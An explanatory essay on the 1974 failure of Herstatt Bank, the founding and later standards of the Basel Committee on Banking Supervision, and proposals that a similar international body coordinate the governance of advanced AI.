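# Herstatt Bank's 1974 Collapse and the Basel Committee as a Model for AI Coordination

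## What happened when Herstatt Bank failed, and why did it lead to a committee?

Bankhaus I. D. Herstatt, a private bank in Cologne, West Germany, closed on 26 June 1974 after losing heavily on foreign currencies. Its closure disrupted payments between banks in several countries for weeks. That autumn, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten industrial countries (the G10) decided to set up a standing committee of bank supervisors, now called the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The committee was based at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, Switzerland, which serves central banks and hosts their meetings. It has no legal powers, yet its standards shape banking law in most of the world. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed it as a model for governments that want to coordinate on AI.

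### Supervisors, floating currencies and the euromarkets

A bank supervisor is a national authority that licenses banks, inspects them and can close them. West Germany's was the Federal Banking Supervisory Office, which belonged to the finance ministry and had a legal duty to cooperate with the central bank, the Bundesbank. In Britain the Bank of England supervised banks itself. Blunden (1977), its head of supervision, wrote in *International co-operation in banking supervision* that the purposes of supervision were to protect depositors and to keep weakness in one bank from undermining the rest. He thought the second had become harder because banks now borrowed from each other as well as from their customers, so a default at a fringe institution could bring down others.

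Supervisors care about solvency and liquidity. A bank is solvent if its assets are worth more than its debts. The difference is its capital, which absorbs losses first. A bank is liquid if it can make the payments that fall due today. A solvent bank can still run short of cash, and a central bank can then lend it some. A loan does not make an insolvent bank solvent, because it adds as much to the bank's debts as to its assets.

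Until the early 1970s the Bretton Woods system pegged the main currencies to the dollar, and trading them carried modest risk. The United States stopped converting dollars into gold in 1971, which *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (Amrein, 2024) treats as the start of the move to flexible rates. The pound floated in June 1972 and the dollar in March 1973 (Schenk, 2021, *The Development of International Correspondent Banking in the USA 1970–89*). Floating rates created a new business for banks, with a new risk of losses. Blunden said some banks had no dealers with experience of floating rates and too little control over the dealers they had.

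Meanwhile, much banking had moved to places where supervisors saw little of it. The euromarkets handled deposits and loans in currencies held outside the countries that issued them, mainly dollars in London. Many American banks set up in London to use a dollar market outside their home regulators' jurisdiction. German banks went to Luxembourg, which in 1967 had abolished minimum reserves, the share of deposits that a bank must leave with the central bank. They could fund themselves more cheaply there. Kemmerer (2023), in *A Lost Game of Bank Bargains*, calls this regulatory arbitrage, which means moving or relabelling an activity so that weaker rules apply.

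In 1972 the Bundesbank ordered the Luxembourg subsidiaries of German banks to send it monthly balance sheet figures, but Luxembourg's banking commissioner answered that local secrecy rules prevented this. A compromise in April 1973 gave the Bundesbank figures on the subsidiaries' business with German residents, but not with clients elsewhere. The Bundesbank wanted the figures for monetary policy, Kemmerer stresses, and was hardly concerned with whether the subsidiaries were making sound loans.

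### The bets and the closure

Herstatt's dealers traded mostly forward contracts, which fix a price today for currency to be delivered later. A bank that has agreed to buy more dollars than it has agreed to sell holds an open position, so it gains if the dollar rises and loses if the dollar falls. After the oil price shock of 1973, Herstatt bet that the dollar would rise, but in January 1974 it fell sharply. By mid-March the bank had lost about DM 250 million, and by mid-June DM 470 million.

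Herr Herstatt, who ran the bank, had assured its supervisor that it kept a limit of DM 25 million on open currency positions, according to the Finance Ministry's August 1974 replies to members of parliament (Deutscher Bundestag, *Zusammenbruch des Bankhauses I. D. Herstatt*, 1974). The loss alone was nearly nineteen times that limit. Currency trading brought in 4, 15 and 9 per cent of the bank's ordinary income in 1970, 1971 and 1972, then 57 per cent in 1973.

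The Bundesbank learned of the losses on the evening of Saturday 22 June, and the Supervisory Office a day later. Hans Gerling, the majority owner, offered to sign an acknowledgement of debt for the DM 470 million but put up no security. The three big banks that Gerling had brought into the talks would not give a guarantee because nobody could tell how large the loss was, and Gerling then withdrew the offer. The talks collapsed on the afternoon of Wednesday 26 June, and the Supervisory Office immediately withdrew the bank's licence. Critics later suggested that a temporary loan might have saved the bank. The ministry replied that Herstatt was deeply insolvent, so liquidity support would not have saved it.

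Banks in Germany had finished their business for the day. In New York it was about half past ten in the morning.

### Why the other side of a trade could lose all of it

Suppose a Frankfurt bank has agreed to sell Herstatt DM 25 million for $10 million, with both payments due on 26 June. Marks move through the German payment system and dollars through New York, which opens hours later. The Frankfurt bank pays its DM 25 million in the morning, but Herstatt closes that afternoon, before the $10 million has gone out in New York. The Frankfurt bank has received nothing in return and must now share whatever the liquidation yields with Herstatt's other creditors.

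If Herstatt had failed a day earlier, the damage would have been small. The Frankfurt bank would have kept its marks and bought the dollars from someone else. If the dollar had meanwhile risen to DM 2.55, the purchase would have cost DM 25.5 million, a loss of DM 500,000. But when the trade is interrupted after the bank has paid its marks, it can lose DM 25 million, fifty times as much, even if the exchange rate doesn't move. This is settlement risk, the risk of paying one side of a currency trade and never receiving the other, and bankers still call it Herstatt risk.

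Banks paying dollars to Herstatt were also at risk. Delbrueck, another German bank, owed Herstatt $12.5 million on 26 June. Its New York bank released the money at 11:36 and 11:37 a.m., an hour after the closure, according to Moore (1979), the United States appeals court opinion in *Delbrueck & Co. v. Manufacturers Hanover Trust Company*. At 11:30, six minutes before the first release, Delbrueck had telexed to stop a different payment, $10 million due the next day, apparently believing that the $12.5 million had already gone. Delbrueck later sued its New York bank for failing to call the money back, and lost because the court held that a transfer was final once released.

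Decisions in New York contributed to the loss, as did decisions in Germany. Chase Manhattan, which held Herstatt's dollar account, froze payments out of it that morning but kept accepting payments in. Karl Klasen, the president of the Bundesbank, objected in a September 1974 letter to Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve (held in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Klasen, Karl (2), 1969* folder). He wrote that the closure order applied only in Germany and that Herstatt had a considerable balance at Chase, and he asked why the American banks had not paid the dollars to those who had already paid their marks. He also rejected the complaint about timing, saying that German law obliged the Supervisory Office to close the bank as soon as the rescue failed, whatever the hour in New York. The ministry had similarly told parliament that any delay would have let some creditors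 withdraw their money at the expense of the others. This seems right as a reading of a German supervisor's duties, but those duties were part of the problem, because nobody in the affair had the job of considering banks in other countries.

### The freeze

Norman remarks in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt* that Herstatt was only the 35th largest bank in Germany, and its failure should have been a local matter. It spread because of how dollar payments worked. New York banks settled international payments through a computer network, the Clearing House Interbank Payments System (CHIPS). Throughout the day they sent money on behalf of foreign banks before the money to cover it had come in, because everyone assumed it would arrive by evening. Charles Coombs of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York told fellow central bankers in Basel that after 26 June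 the banks had held back payments until each account was in credit, which virtually froze the clearing. On two or three consecutive days, clearing continued until one in the morning.

On 1 July the New York Clearing House, the banks' own association, announced that, to get round the blockage, a bank could release a payment and still recall it until ten o'clock the next morning. Walter Wriston, who headed Citibank at the time, recalled this as a simple device that worked in *Dumb Networks and Smart Capital* (Wriston, 2007). That was a fair description for New York, but everyone else now received dollars that could be recalled the next morning. London's clearing banks refused to accept sterling payments that continental banks had made conditional on money arriving in New York. On 16 July their chairman telexed Wriston, who also chaired the Clearing House, to ask for an immediate return to unconditional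 payments, and a week later the Dutch bankers' association also protested.

The Bank of England's files show how this affected ordinary business. Schroders, a London merchant bank, could still raise six-month deposits, but doing so took half a day instead of five minutes. Charterhouse Japhet, a smaller bank, could get no currency quotations in Switzerland and could trade only for immediate delivery in America. On 18 July the Governor of the Bank of England agreed to let it be known, "delicately", that the Bank would consider helping British banks in difficulty. Yet Coombs had reported early that month that New York banks were recalling only two or three payments a day, all from small banks. The harm seems to have come mainly from the possibility of a recall.

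The Clearing House restored final payments on 4 November 1974. American Banker's *Bankhaus Herstatt Icon of Systemic Risk* (2011) puts the losses to banks from New York to Singapore at about $620 million.

Wriston maintained that government agencies played no part in the crisis and that the Clearing House handled all of it. His account is accurate for the recall rule but omits the Bank of England's offer. Schenk also finds that the Federal Reserve later pressured the New York banks into further reform.

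### What the authorities had known

The German authorities had early and repeated warnings about Herstatt. The best evidence for this is in the ministry's own defence of the authorities.

On 24 March 1972, more than two years before Herstatt failed, the Bundesbank noted a tip from Switzerland about the bank's large currency dealings. It contacted the bank and found nothing definite. From the middle of 1973, bankers in Düsseldorf and Cologne passed around rumours, which the Supervisory Office raised with Herstatt's managers several times. The managers denied taking risks. In January 1974 there were rumours of heavy losses, and Herr Herstatt denied these too. When the central bank governors met in Basel on 11 and 12 February, representatives of foreign central banks told Klasen in person about the scale of Herstatt's forward dealing. Two weeks later the Supervisory Office wrote to ask the bank's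 auditor to pay special attention to the currency business. The auditor found no losses and gave the accounts a clean certificate.

The ministry maintained that the Bundesbank and the Supervisory Office had used every means available to avoid an open insolvency. The one figure that might have justified intervention, the jump in currency income in 1973, was in an audit report that the Supervisory Office received on 18 June 1974, eight days before the closure. This is a reasonable defence of how the authorities handled the accounts, but a weaker one of how they handled the rumours. Each time a warning came in, they asked the bank's own managers or the auditor it had hired. The banking act provided for a special audit, but the ministry conceded that the February request had not formally been for one. In August, the ministry could not say whether the losses had already existed when the auditor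 looked in March, and left that question to the public prosecutor.

So a warning had been shared across borders at the governors' own meeting in Basel four months before the failure. The problem arose later, in one country's inspection of one bank. This matters for judging the committee because the first thing the governors asked of it was a better exchange of warnings.

### The committee and its aims

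In September 1974 the governors issued a statement on the euromarkets. They said they would not set detailed rules in advance for emergency lending, but that the means existed and they would use them if necessary. Kemmerer calls the wording deliberately vague, and people interpreted it differently. Blunden later described an agreement that central banks had a duty to act as lender of last resort to their own banks' euromarket business. Bundesbank officials thought it covered the general liquidity of markets but not the rescue of any particular bank.

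Amrein dates the decision to create the committee to the same month. Its stated task was to exchange more information about banks in international markets and, where appropriate, to tighten the rules on currency positions. It was first called the Committee on Banking Regulations and Supervisory Practices. According to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, it first met in February 1975, though Drach (2018), in *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution*, gives the date as January. Blunden was the first chairman. The members came from twelve countries, the G10 plus Switzerland and Luxembourg, which included most of the places where large international banks had their head offices or did business. Each country was to send two delegates. About half of them worked in supervision and half in the foreign exchange departments of central banks.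 Drach describes them as senior officials with real authority at home, who sat in Basel as experts for the governors.

Blunden gave the clearest account of the committee's purpose in a June 1977 talk to a summer school for bankers in Stockholm. Much of it concerns trust. Early signs of trouble often come as market gossip or confidential remarks by bankers, and secrecy laws barred some supervisors from repeating them. Blunden said that supervisors who could talk did so far more easily with people they knew well, who would treat an unconfirmed report as unconfirmed. The first practical test came in 1976, when a small group of banks around the Banque pour l'Amérique du Sud collapsed. Supervisors in four countries relied on relationships they had made in Basel to deal with it together, and the markets barely noticed. This is one case involving a small group of banks, described by the committee's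 own chairman, but nobody managed that kind of cooperation when Herstatt failed in June 1974.

The committee also wanted every foreign bank office to be supervised. It divided responsibility between the authority where the bank had its head office and the authority where the foreign office operated, an arrangement known as the Concordat. Blunden said the principles barely amounted to guidelines. They were an early example of soft law, meaning agreed standards that create no legal duty until a country writes them into its own rules.

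Blunden was just as clear about what the founders had turned down. A supranational supervisor was out of the question, because governments guarded bank supervision as a national prerogative and the political commitment to give it up was not "conceivable in the foreseeable future". The committee also considered a separate reporting system, with an international body collecting figures on all international banking to spot danger, and soon dropped it. Such a system would have duplicated national returns, conflicted with the law in many countries and been very hard to coordinate. Nor did the committee try to harmonise supervision, that is, to make the national systems the same. Britain had fewer than ten large domestic deposit banks, most with head offices in London, while the United States had 14,000 deposit banks, each confined to a state or a smaller area, and Blunden thought it foolish to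 impose one system on both. (The committee later went a long way towards harmonising one thing, bank capital, in its accord of 1988.)

Schenk (2024), in *Moving Money*, takes a less favorable view of the committee's early years. The governors had asked for an early warning system, but the committee was diverted into working out who supervised which branches and subsidiaries. Central banks did not want to dilute their sovereignty, and none would act as lender of last resort for international payments. Blunden would have answered that warnings had to come from national supervisors anyway, so it was useful to help those supervisors improve. He said that in the committee's first two years, delegates from virtually every member country reported changes at home that they attributed to what they had learned from the others. Given how supervision failed at Herstatt, those changes may have been more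 useful than another channel for tips.

### One crisis or several

Herstatt was one of several banks in trouble in 1974, though short histories usually go straight from its failure to the Basel Committee, and the BIS names it as the notable case among the disturbances of the time. Franklin National Bank in New York was openly in trouble by May, a month before Herstatt failed, and its problems included heavy losses on currency trading. Time's *Collapse on the Rhine*, a report from that summer, put the currency losses of the Union Bank of Switzerland at $50 million and those of Westdeutsche Landesbank, a large German public bank, at perhaps $110 million. Lloyds, one of the big British banks, also had trading losses that summer, and Britain was already in a crisis among its smaller lenders. Drach places the committee's creation after a series of failures in Germany, Britain and the United States.

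Supervisors had begun meeting across borders before Herstatt failed. Officials from the European Economic Community formed a working group in 1969, which became permanent in 1972 as the Groupe de Contact. It was already discussing inspections of foreign subsidiaries, the euromarkets and ways to measure solvency. The European Commission had a draft directive on banking in 1972, and Mourlon-Druol, in *Banking Union in Historical Perspective*, finds that the Commission's initial project did not arise from a crisis. Blunden credited the Groupe de Contact with the first confidential relationships between supervisors, but thought its membership was too narrow because international banking extended far beyond the Community.

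The bank failures of 1974 made cooperation among supervisors more urgent and extended it to the Americans, the Japanese and the Swiss. Herstatt probably contributed more to this than Franklin National or the others, because its closure was the one that stopped payments between countries. Without these failures, a committee might well have formed anyway, but later and perhaps only in Europe. The G10 would probably not have agreed on one within three months without the experience of the Groupe de Contact and the governors' habit of meeting in Basel.

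The committee did not close the gap between payments that gave Herstatt risk its name. When New York went back to final payments in November 1974, a bank that sold marks for dollars again paid the marks hours before it received the dollars. The eventual remedy was payment-versus-payment, in which a single institution takes in both sides of a trade and releases neither until it has both. CLS Bank, which does this, dates from 1997 but began operating in 2002, twenty-eight years after Herstatt closed, and then only for a limited range of currencies and banks.

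## How did a committee without legal powers come to set rules that banks obey?

The Basel Committee finished the Concordat in its first year, as a short, non-binding report to the G10 governors dated 26 September 1975. In 1988 the same committee agreed on a minimum for bank capital, and within a few years every member country had written it into its own rules. The debt crisis of the 1980s and American worries about foreign competition drove much of the change.

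### The Concordat applied to one bank

Ente Luigi Einaudi's *International Banking* (1981), a set of conference papers, reprints the Concordat in full. The Concordat divided duties between the host authority, where a foreign office operates, and the parent authority, where the bank has its head office, so that no foreign office would escape supervision.

Suppose a Frankfurt bank has a branch in London and a subsidiary in Luxembourg. The branch is legally part of the bank, while the subsidiary is a separate company that the bank owns. The host authorities, the Bank of England and Luxembourg's banking commissioner, have first responsibility for supervising liquidity, because only an authority on the spot can watch it continuously. Responsibility for solvency depends on the legal form. The branch cannot become insolvent separately from the bank, so the German supervisor oversees its solvency.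 The subsidiary has its own capital and can fail by itself, so the Luxembourg commissioner has first responsibility for its solvency. The host authority also has first responsibility for the solvency of a joint venture, a bank with two or more parents. Responsibility for currency positions, which had ruined Herstatt, was divided in the same way where the concern was the bank's safety.

These were only starting points, and the committee wrote that it could not draw up "clear-cut rules" for every situation. The German supervisor still had to consider the Luxembourg subsidiary, because the Frankfurt bank might feel morally committed to rescuing it. The committee wanted host authorities to pass reports to parent authorities and let them inspect, but acknowledged that bank secrecy laws often made this impossible. "Many" of its members, though presumably not all, thought the laws should change.

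The Concordat stayed secret until March 1981, when Peter Cooke, Blunden's successor as chairman, released it. The secrecy bothered the US Congress, which asked its audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to look into international bank supervision. GAO's *International Coordination of Bank Supervision* (1986) records that the auditors had no direct access to the committee's work and could not attend a 1984 conference of supervisors.

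### Ambrosiano and BCCI

In 1975 the committee noted that one country might class an office as a bank when another did not. In 1982 the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano failed, along with a Luxembourg company it owned. The company was technically a holding company, so neither Italy nor Luxembourg supervised it, and neither government took responsibility for it.

A remedy was already available in consolidated supervision, in which the parent authority examines a bank's worldwide business as a whole, whatever companies it runs through. According to Amrein, the committee had proposed this in 1978. In June 1979 the president of the BIS wrote to supervisors on the governors' behalf, urging them to adopt it. The European Commission later drafted a directive on the subject and acknowledged in its explanatory notes that the governors had influenced the timing. The notes also listed four member states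 with no provision for consolidated supervision, including Italy and Luxembourg.

The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks’ Foreign Establishments* (1983) replaced the Concordat that May. Under the new version, the German supervisor in the example shares responsibility for the Luxembourg subsidiary's solvency. It must also ensure that any holding company in the group is adequately supervised, or stop the bank from using one. Host and parent authorities were to judge each other's competence, and a host authority could refuse a bank whose parent authority was inadequate. In June the European Economic Community adopted Council Directive 83/350/EEC (1983), which legally required its members to supervise banks on a consolidated basis.

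The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) was a harder case. It had a holding company in Luxembourg, main banks there and in the Cayman Islands, and branches in over 70 countries. GAO's *International Banking* (1994) explains that BCCI could move transactions between the books of units in different countries, out of sight of supervisors and auditors. Luxembourg was the parent authority, but 98 per cent of the group's activities lay outside its jurisdiction. In 1985 it told the other supervisors that it could not supervise the group, and suggested that BCCI incorporate separately in Britain so that the Bank of England could take over supervision. No supervisor was prepared to lead. Several formed a "college" in 1987 to share information, and in July 1991 regulators around the world seized the bank.

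GAO concluded that the 1983 principles were adequate and that supervisors had failed to apply them. This seems only partly right, because the principles gave the leading role to the country where a bank had chosen to make its legal home, and BCCI had chosen one that could not perform that role. The committee evidently saw the problem. Its *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) told supervisors to agree on a different division of work where the usual one did not suit the bank. The standards also gave host authorities a firmer instruction to keep out any foreign bank that lacked a parent authority capable of consolidated supervision, or to supervise its local offices themselves.

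### The turn to common capital rules

So far the supervisors had agreed on who would supervise which office and had mostly left each other's rules alone, as the founders intended. Capital rules were harder to leave to each country because they affect competition. Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors, so a bank that can fund its loans with less capital can usually charge less for them. If one country raises its capital requirement alone, its banks may lose business to foreign banks.

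The Latin American debt crisis that began in 1982 raised doubts about whether many large banks were solvent. Amrein traces an important push for international convergence of capital requirements to the US Congress, which was debating an increase in the American contribution to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 1983. Congress demanded a review of capital requirements for large American banks, and it asked for international convergence as well because it feared that these banks would lose ground to foreign competitors. The main worry was Japanese banks, which had much lower capital ratios than their American rivals and controlled about an eighth of US bank assets.

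In 1984 Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, suggested to the governors in Basel that banks hold capital of at least 5 per cent of their assets. The governors rejected this. The committee went on comparing national definitions, but in early 1986 the GAO found that its members still differed over what counted as capital, how to measure it and how much was enough.

In January 1987 the United States and Britain bypassed the committee and announced their own agreement, which set a common definition of capital and weighted assets by risk. They extended it to Japan later that year. The committee's members then agreed on a common framework in December, and the governors adopted it in July 1988.

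GAO's 1994 account attributes the agreement to common interests. Regulators everywhere feared that bank capital was declining, and each knew that acting alone would be self-defeating. This explains why a deal was possible, but not why it came within a year of the Anglo-American announcement, after years of slow progress. The other members probably saw that the countries with the largest financial centres would go ahead without them.

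The accord required banks to hold capital of at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. The figure was a compromise after proposals of 10 per cent in 1985 and 9 per cent in 1987. At least half had to be Tier 1 capital, meaning shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves. The rest could be Tier 2, which included hidden reserves and subordinated debt, which a bank repays only after its other debts. American and British banks could not reach the target unless subordinated debt counted.

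### How the ratio works, and how to game it

The capital ratio is a bank's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. To find the risk-weighted assets, the bank multiplies each loan by one of the accord's five weights and adds up the results. Suppose a bank lends $100 million each to the government of a rich country, another bank in such a country, and a company.

| Borrower | Loan | Weight | Risk-weighted amount | Capital needed at 8% |
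|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | $100m | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Bank | $100m | 20% | $20m | $1.6m |
| Company | $100m | 100% | $100m | $8m |
| Total | $300m | | $120m | $9.6m |

With $9.6 million of capital the bank just meets the minimum, although this is only 3.2 per cent of what it has lent.

The bank can now take more risk without needing more capital. It might replace the company loan with a loan to a riskier company that pays more interest. Both loans have a weight of 100 per cent, so the ratio stays at 8 per cent. Or it might lend only to other banks. Those loans have a weight of 20 per cent, so $600 million of them would count as $120 million, which its $9.6 million of capital could support. A loss of 1.6 per cent on the loans would then wipe out that capital.

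Later versions of the rules opened another route to regulatory arbitrage by letting large banks calculate risk with their own models. If the bank's model gives the company loan a weight of 60 per cent, risk-weighted assets fall from $120 million to $80 million and the ratio rises from 8 to 12 per cent, though the loans and the capital are the same. A good model might justify the lower weight, but the bank profits from a low one whether or not it is correct.

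### What makes the standards bind

Members endorsed the 1988 accord but never signed it as a treaty, and it applied to banks through domestic law. Representatives promised to work for the adoption of the committee's agreements in their own countries, and they could often change their own agencies' regulations. GAO noted in 1986, however, that tax and accounting rules were usually outside their control and that some changes needed legislation. Supervisors later told GAO that they reached more substantial agreements because they did not have to ask their governments for permission first.

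There is strong evidence that the committee's rules take effect through national law and supervision. By 1994 every member had implemented the Basel accord. In 1989 the European Economic Community had turned most of it into law through two directives, choosing it over ratios that its own advisory committee had developed. Banks obey these rules, like other banking law, because their own supervisor can punish them. This does not explain why a country would adopt the rules, particularly one with no seat on the committee.

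Banks obeyed the committee's rules partly because regulators controlled access to their markets. By 1976, New York State had refused to let BCCI in because the bank had no suitable main regulator. After BCCI's collapse, Congress required the Federal Reserve to consider whether a foreign bank had comprehensive, consolidated supervision at home before approving a new branch. Foreign banks then held $867 billion of assets in the United States, 22 per cent of the country's banking assets, so their governments had good reason to take notice. The committee itself was considering banning branches of banks from countries that did not enforce its new standards, according to *Bank for International Settlements Considers Sanctions Against Central Banks* (1992).

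Denying foreign banks market access has limits as a sanction. The Federal Reserve charged in 1991 that BCCI's senior officials had secretly and illegally acquired an American bank. If so, they got round New York's refusal. Supervisors also told GAO that declaring another country's supervision inadequate was diplomatically awkward. The access rules mainly concerned consolidated supervision, so they are better evidence for the spread of that principle than of the 8 per cent ratio.

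Pressure from investors and rating agencies is plausible but harder to show. At the end of 1991, a year before the deadline, most of the larger international banks were already above the required 8 per cent capital ratio. Investors may have been marking down banks with less capital, but the banks also knew the rule was coming and would have wanted to be ready for it.

The IMF and the World Bank assess countries' bank supervision against a separate set of Basel standards, the Core Principles of 1997. They assess many countries outside the committee. A government that wants an IMF loan has a reason to care about the result, whereas a rich country can more easily ignore it. The effect of the assessments themselves is hard to isolate because they can come alongside loan conditions and advice.

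The evidence for peer review is better. GAO recommended it in 1994, citing the international task force on money laundering, whose members already inspected each other. The committee began its reviews in 2012 and by 2016 had covered the risk-based capital rules of all its members. According to the BIS history, many members brought their rules closer to the standard during the reviews. This is the committee's account of its own programme, but others can check changes in a country's published rules fairly easily.

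The evidence is therefore strongest for domestic law, and market access probably did the most to get reluctant countries to adopt the rules. Peer review seems to have corrected details in countries that had already agreed to them.

### The record

Obeying the rules did not always make banks safe. Christopher Kobrak and Michael Troege's 2015 history, *From Basel to Bailouts*, criticises the rules for targeting the wrong risks, and the dates lend some support to this criticism. Herstatt failed because of its currency trading, yet the 1988 accord covered only credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay. A capital requirement for currency and other market risks took effect at the end of 1997, more than twenty-three years after Herstatt closed. A minimum standard for liquidity came only after the 2008 crisis.

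The committee's defence is that it regarded credit risk as the main danger to banks and always meant to extend the accord. This is reasonable for 1988, when the debt crisis was recent. It is a weaker answer to Drach, who faults the committee for inaction before that crisis broke in 1982. The committee did issue advice on managing the risks of lending abroad, but banks faced no common capital requirement while the loans were growing.

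The financial crisis of 2007–09 was a much larger failure. In 2004, after almost six years of work, the committee had published a revised framework, Basel II, intended to match capital more closely to risk. The committee itself says that banks entered the crisis with too little liquidity and too much debt relative to their capital. At the height of the crisis, many people stopped believing the capital ratios banks reported. The committee's own studies then found a "worrying" degree of variability in how banks calculated their risk weights. Countries had adopted Basel II at different speeds, so it would be wrong to blame the crisis on Basel II alone, but the problem with the weights was much the same as in the example of the three loans.

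The committee responded with Basel III, issued in 2010 and completed in 2017. It requires banks to hold more equity, and enough cash to get through thirty days of stress. It also sets a leverage ratio, under which a bank's Tier 1 capital must be at least 3 per cent of its total exposures, whatever their risk weights. The bank that lent $600 million to other banks would need $18 million under this rule, nearly twice what the 1988 accord required. The 2017 reforms also limit the benefit of internal models through an "output floor". When the floor is fully in force, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure under the standard weights. If the standard weights give $120 million, the bank in the example must use at least $87 million, even if its model gives $80 million.

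These changes address the faults the committee found. They also make the rules longer and more expensive for banks, and some members have been slow to adopt the last part.

### Basel III in late 2026

The United States has still not adopted the final part of the package, nine years after the committee completed it. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other American regulators issued three new proposals and rescinded a controversial one from 2023 (R Street Institute, 2026, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*). The new proposals set no implementation deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). On 1 December the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

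The March plan would cut American banks' capital requirements by about 5 per cent, whereas an earlier version might have raised them by 20 per cent, according to *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), a brief report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The cut would not necessarily put the United States below the Basel standard, which is a minimum that members may exceed.

Most of Britain's version of Basel 3.1 is due to start on 1 January 2027, a date set by its regulator. British banks expect quite different results from it. Barclays faces an increase in risk-weighted assets that could reduce the relief it gets elsewhere in its requirements, while Lloyds expects to gain in two ways (Mok, 2026, *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes*). The European Union has applied most of the package since January 2025 but postponed the new rules for market risk. It granted temporary relief on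 those rules in June 2026, but this has done little to encourage European banks to use their own models (Bautzer, 2026, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*).

The other members now appear to be adjusting to the Americans on market risk. In April, Britain was reviewing the American and European proposals before settling its own rules for banks' models (Devasabai, 2026, *BoE's Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models*). Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already operate under the new market-risk rules, think their regulators could still follow the softer American version (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*).

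## Who has proposed a Basel-style body for AI, and what would it do?

People who want a Basel Committee for AI may mean a forum like the one of 1975, where supervisors exchanged warnings while each country kept its own rules, or an accord like the one of 1988, which gave supervisors a common capital ratio.

A copy of the 1975 committee would need national authorities that already watch the frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A copy of the accords would also need something that everyone can measure and that is reasonably related to the danger. The accords are therefore harder to copy, but the most detailed design is based on them. Other writers have used the national supervisors who enforce the rules as their model, rather than the committee.

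### A forum of national authorities

In January 2024, Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee and governor of the Bank of Spain, told the Financial Times that AI needed a coordinated global response. According to Fortune's report of the interview, he called the degree of coordination on financial stability "really remarkable" because he saw nothing like it in other fields, and he thought those fields could draw on the experience to some extent. In Fortune's account, he did not describe a body or suggest who should sit on it. He also said that nobody could solve the problems of AI or climate "without a common international agreement". If he meant a treaty, the Basel Committee is an odd example, since it has never had one.

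Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) goes into much more detail. It opens with the company's own proposals, followed by chapters by outside experts on several international bodies. Christina Parajon Skinner, who wrote the chapter on financial bodies, gives four reasons for having them. They make regulatory arbitrage harder, fill gaps in what each supervisor knows, build enough trust between officials for them to cooperate in a crisis, and put pressure on countries that fall behind. Of these four, only sharing knowledge and building trust were aims of the 1975 committee.

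Skinner thinks these bodies have coordinated ideas fairly well, but she points out that no legislature authorised them. Outsiders also cannot easily find out who sits in the working groups, so interest groups could capture them unnoticed. She compares the Basel Committee with the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which deals with money laundering and has had more trouble getting countries to comply. Large international banks have their head offices in relatively few countries, while money laundering goes on in many, and these differ in their ability and will to enforce rules. An AI body would have a membership problem like Basel's if it dealt only with frontier AI developers, and one more like FATF's if it had to deal with everyone who might misuse a model.

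Microsoft's own plan borrows from several bodies. A network of AI safety institutes, the government offices that test advanced models, would develop common safety standards with help from companies, universities and civil society. Developers would tell their home government when they trained a highly capable model, and governments would share high-level information from these reports with each other. This exchange is the part of the plan closest to the Basel Committee's work in 1975. Governments would also license the companies that supply computing power for training, and these companies would help check that developers met the standards.

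Microsoft develops AI and sells computing power, so it would have to follow these rules and would gain from having the same ones everywhere. It did have a real inconsistency to point to. In 2024 the United States required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the European Union drew its line at 10²⁵, a tenth as much. (The United States has since revoked its order.)

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of large economies set up after the 2008 financial crisis, is a different model. Finance ministries sit on it alongside central banks and supervisors. Much of its work is looking for new dangers across the financial system and pressing governments to deal with them. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman had the FSB in mind when they proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board in Foreign Affairs in 2023. Their board would watch for AI risks that could destabilise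 countries and would coordinate the response, whereas a committee modelled on the Basel accords would write minimum rules for developers. The two jobs overlap somewhat, because the FSB also sets standards. Skinner finds it difficult to say what effect the FSB's early warnings have had.

### A standard for countries to adopt

*Scaling and Sustaining Standards* is a case study of the Basel accords for people who might write standards for AI or biosecurity. It draws on about six weeks of research funded by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It recommends starting with the countries that matter most, keeping the first version simple and revising it later. The G10 was a small group with most of the world's banking capital. Its first accord was too simple to control risk well, but over 100 jurisdictions have since adopted the accords to some degree. The case study also stresses continuous consultation,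 which took many years, and a permanent secretariat to organise it.

The history only partly supports this, because years of consultation produced no capital standard until the United States and Britain made their own deal. The case study acknowledges this by listing American pressure among the causes. It also recommends as much transparency as possible to build trust, yet Blunden's supervisors could share rumours partly because they met in private. Transparency is probably more useful for a capital standard, which banks and legislatures have to accept, than for a forum for sharing unconfirmed reports.

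The author is not keen on an early attempt at a Basel-like standard for AI. People do not agree enough about the risks, and consensus takes so long that nobody should count on standards to slow AI down. Voluntary standards might still be worth having now, mainly to assemble the people and procedures that a later standard would need.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written partly by Google DeepMind and OpenAI staff, goes further and proposes a specific body. Its Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries implement them and perhaps monitor whether they comply. Governments could run it alone or with companies and civil society. Common standards would save each regulator from working out the necessary rules alone and reduce friction for companies that operate in several countries.

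They model this work on FATF and the international organisations for civil aviation and telecommunications, but the incentives they suggest are familiar from banking. A country might refuse AI from places the organisation had not certified, much as supervisors came to keep out foreign banks without adequate supervision at home. Access to advanced AI or computing power could be a reward for taking part.

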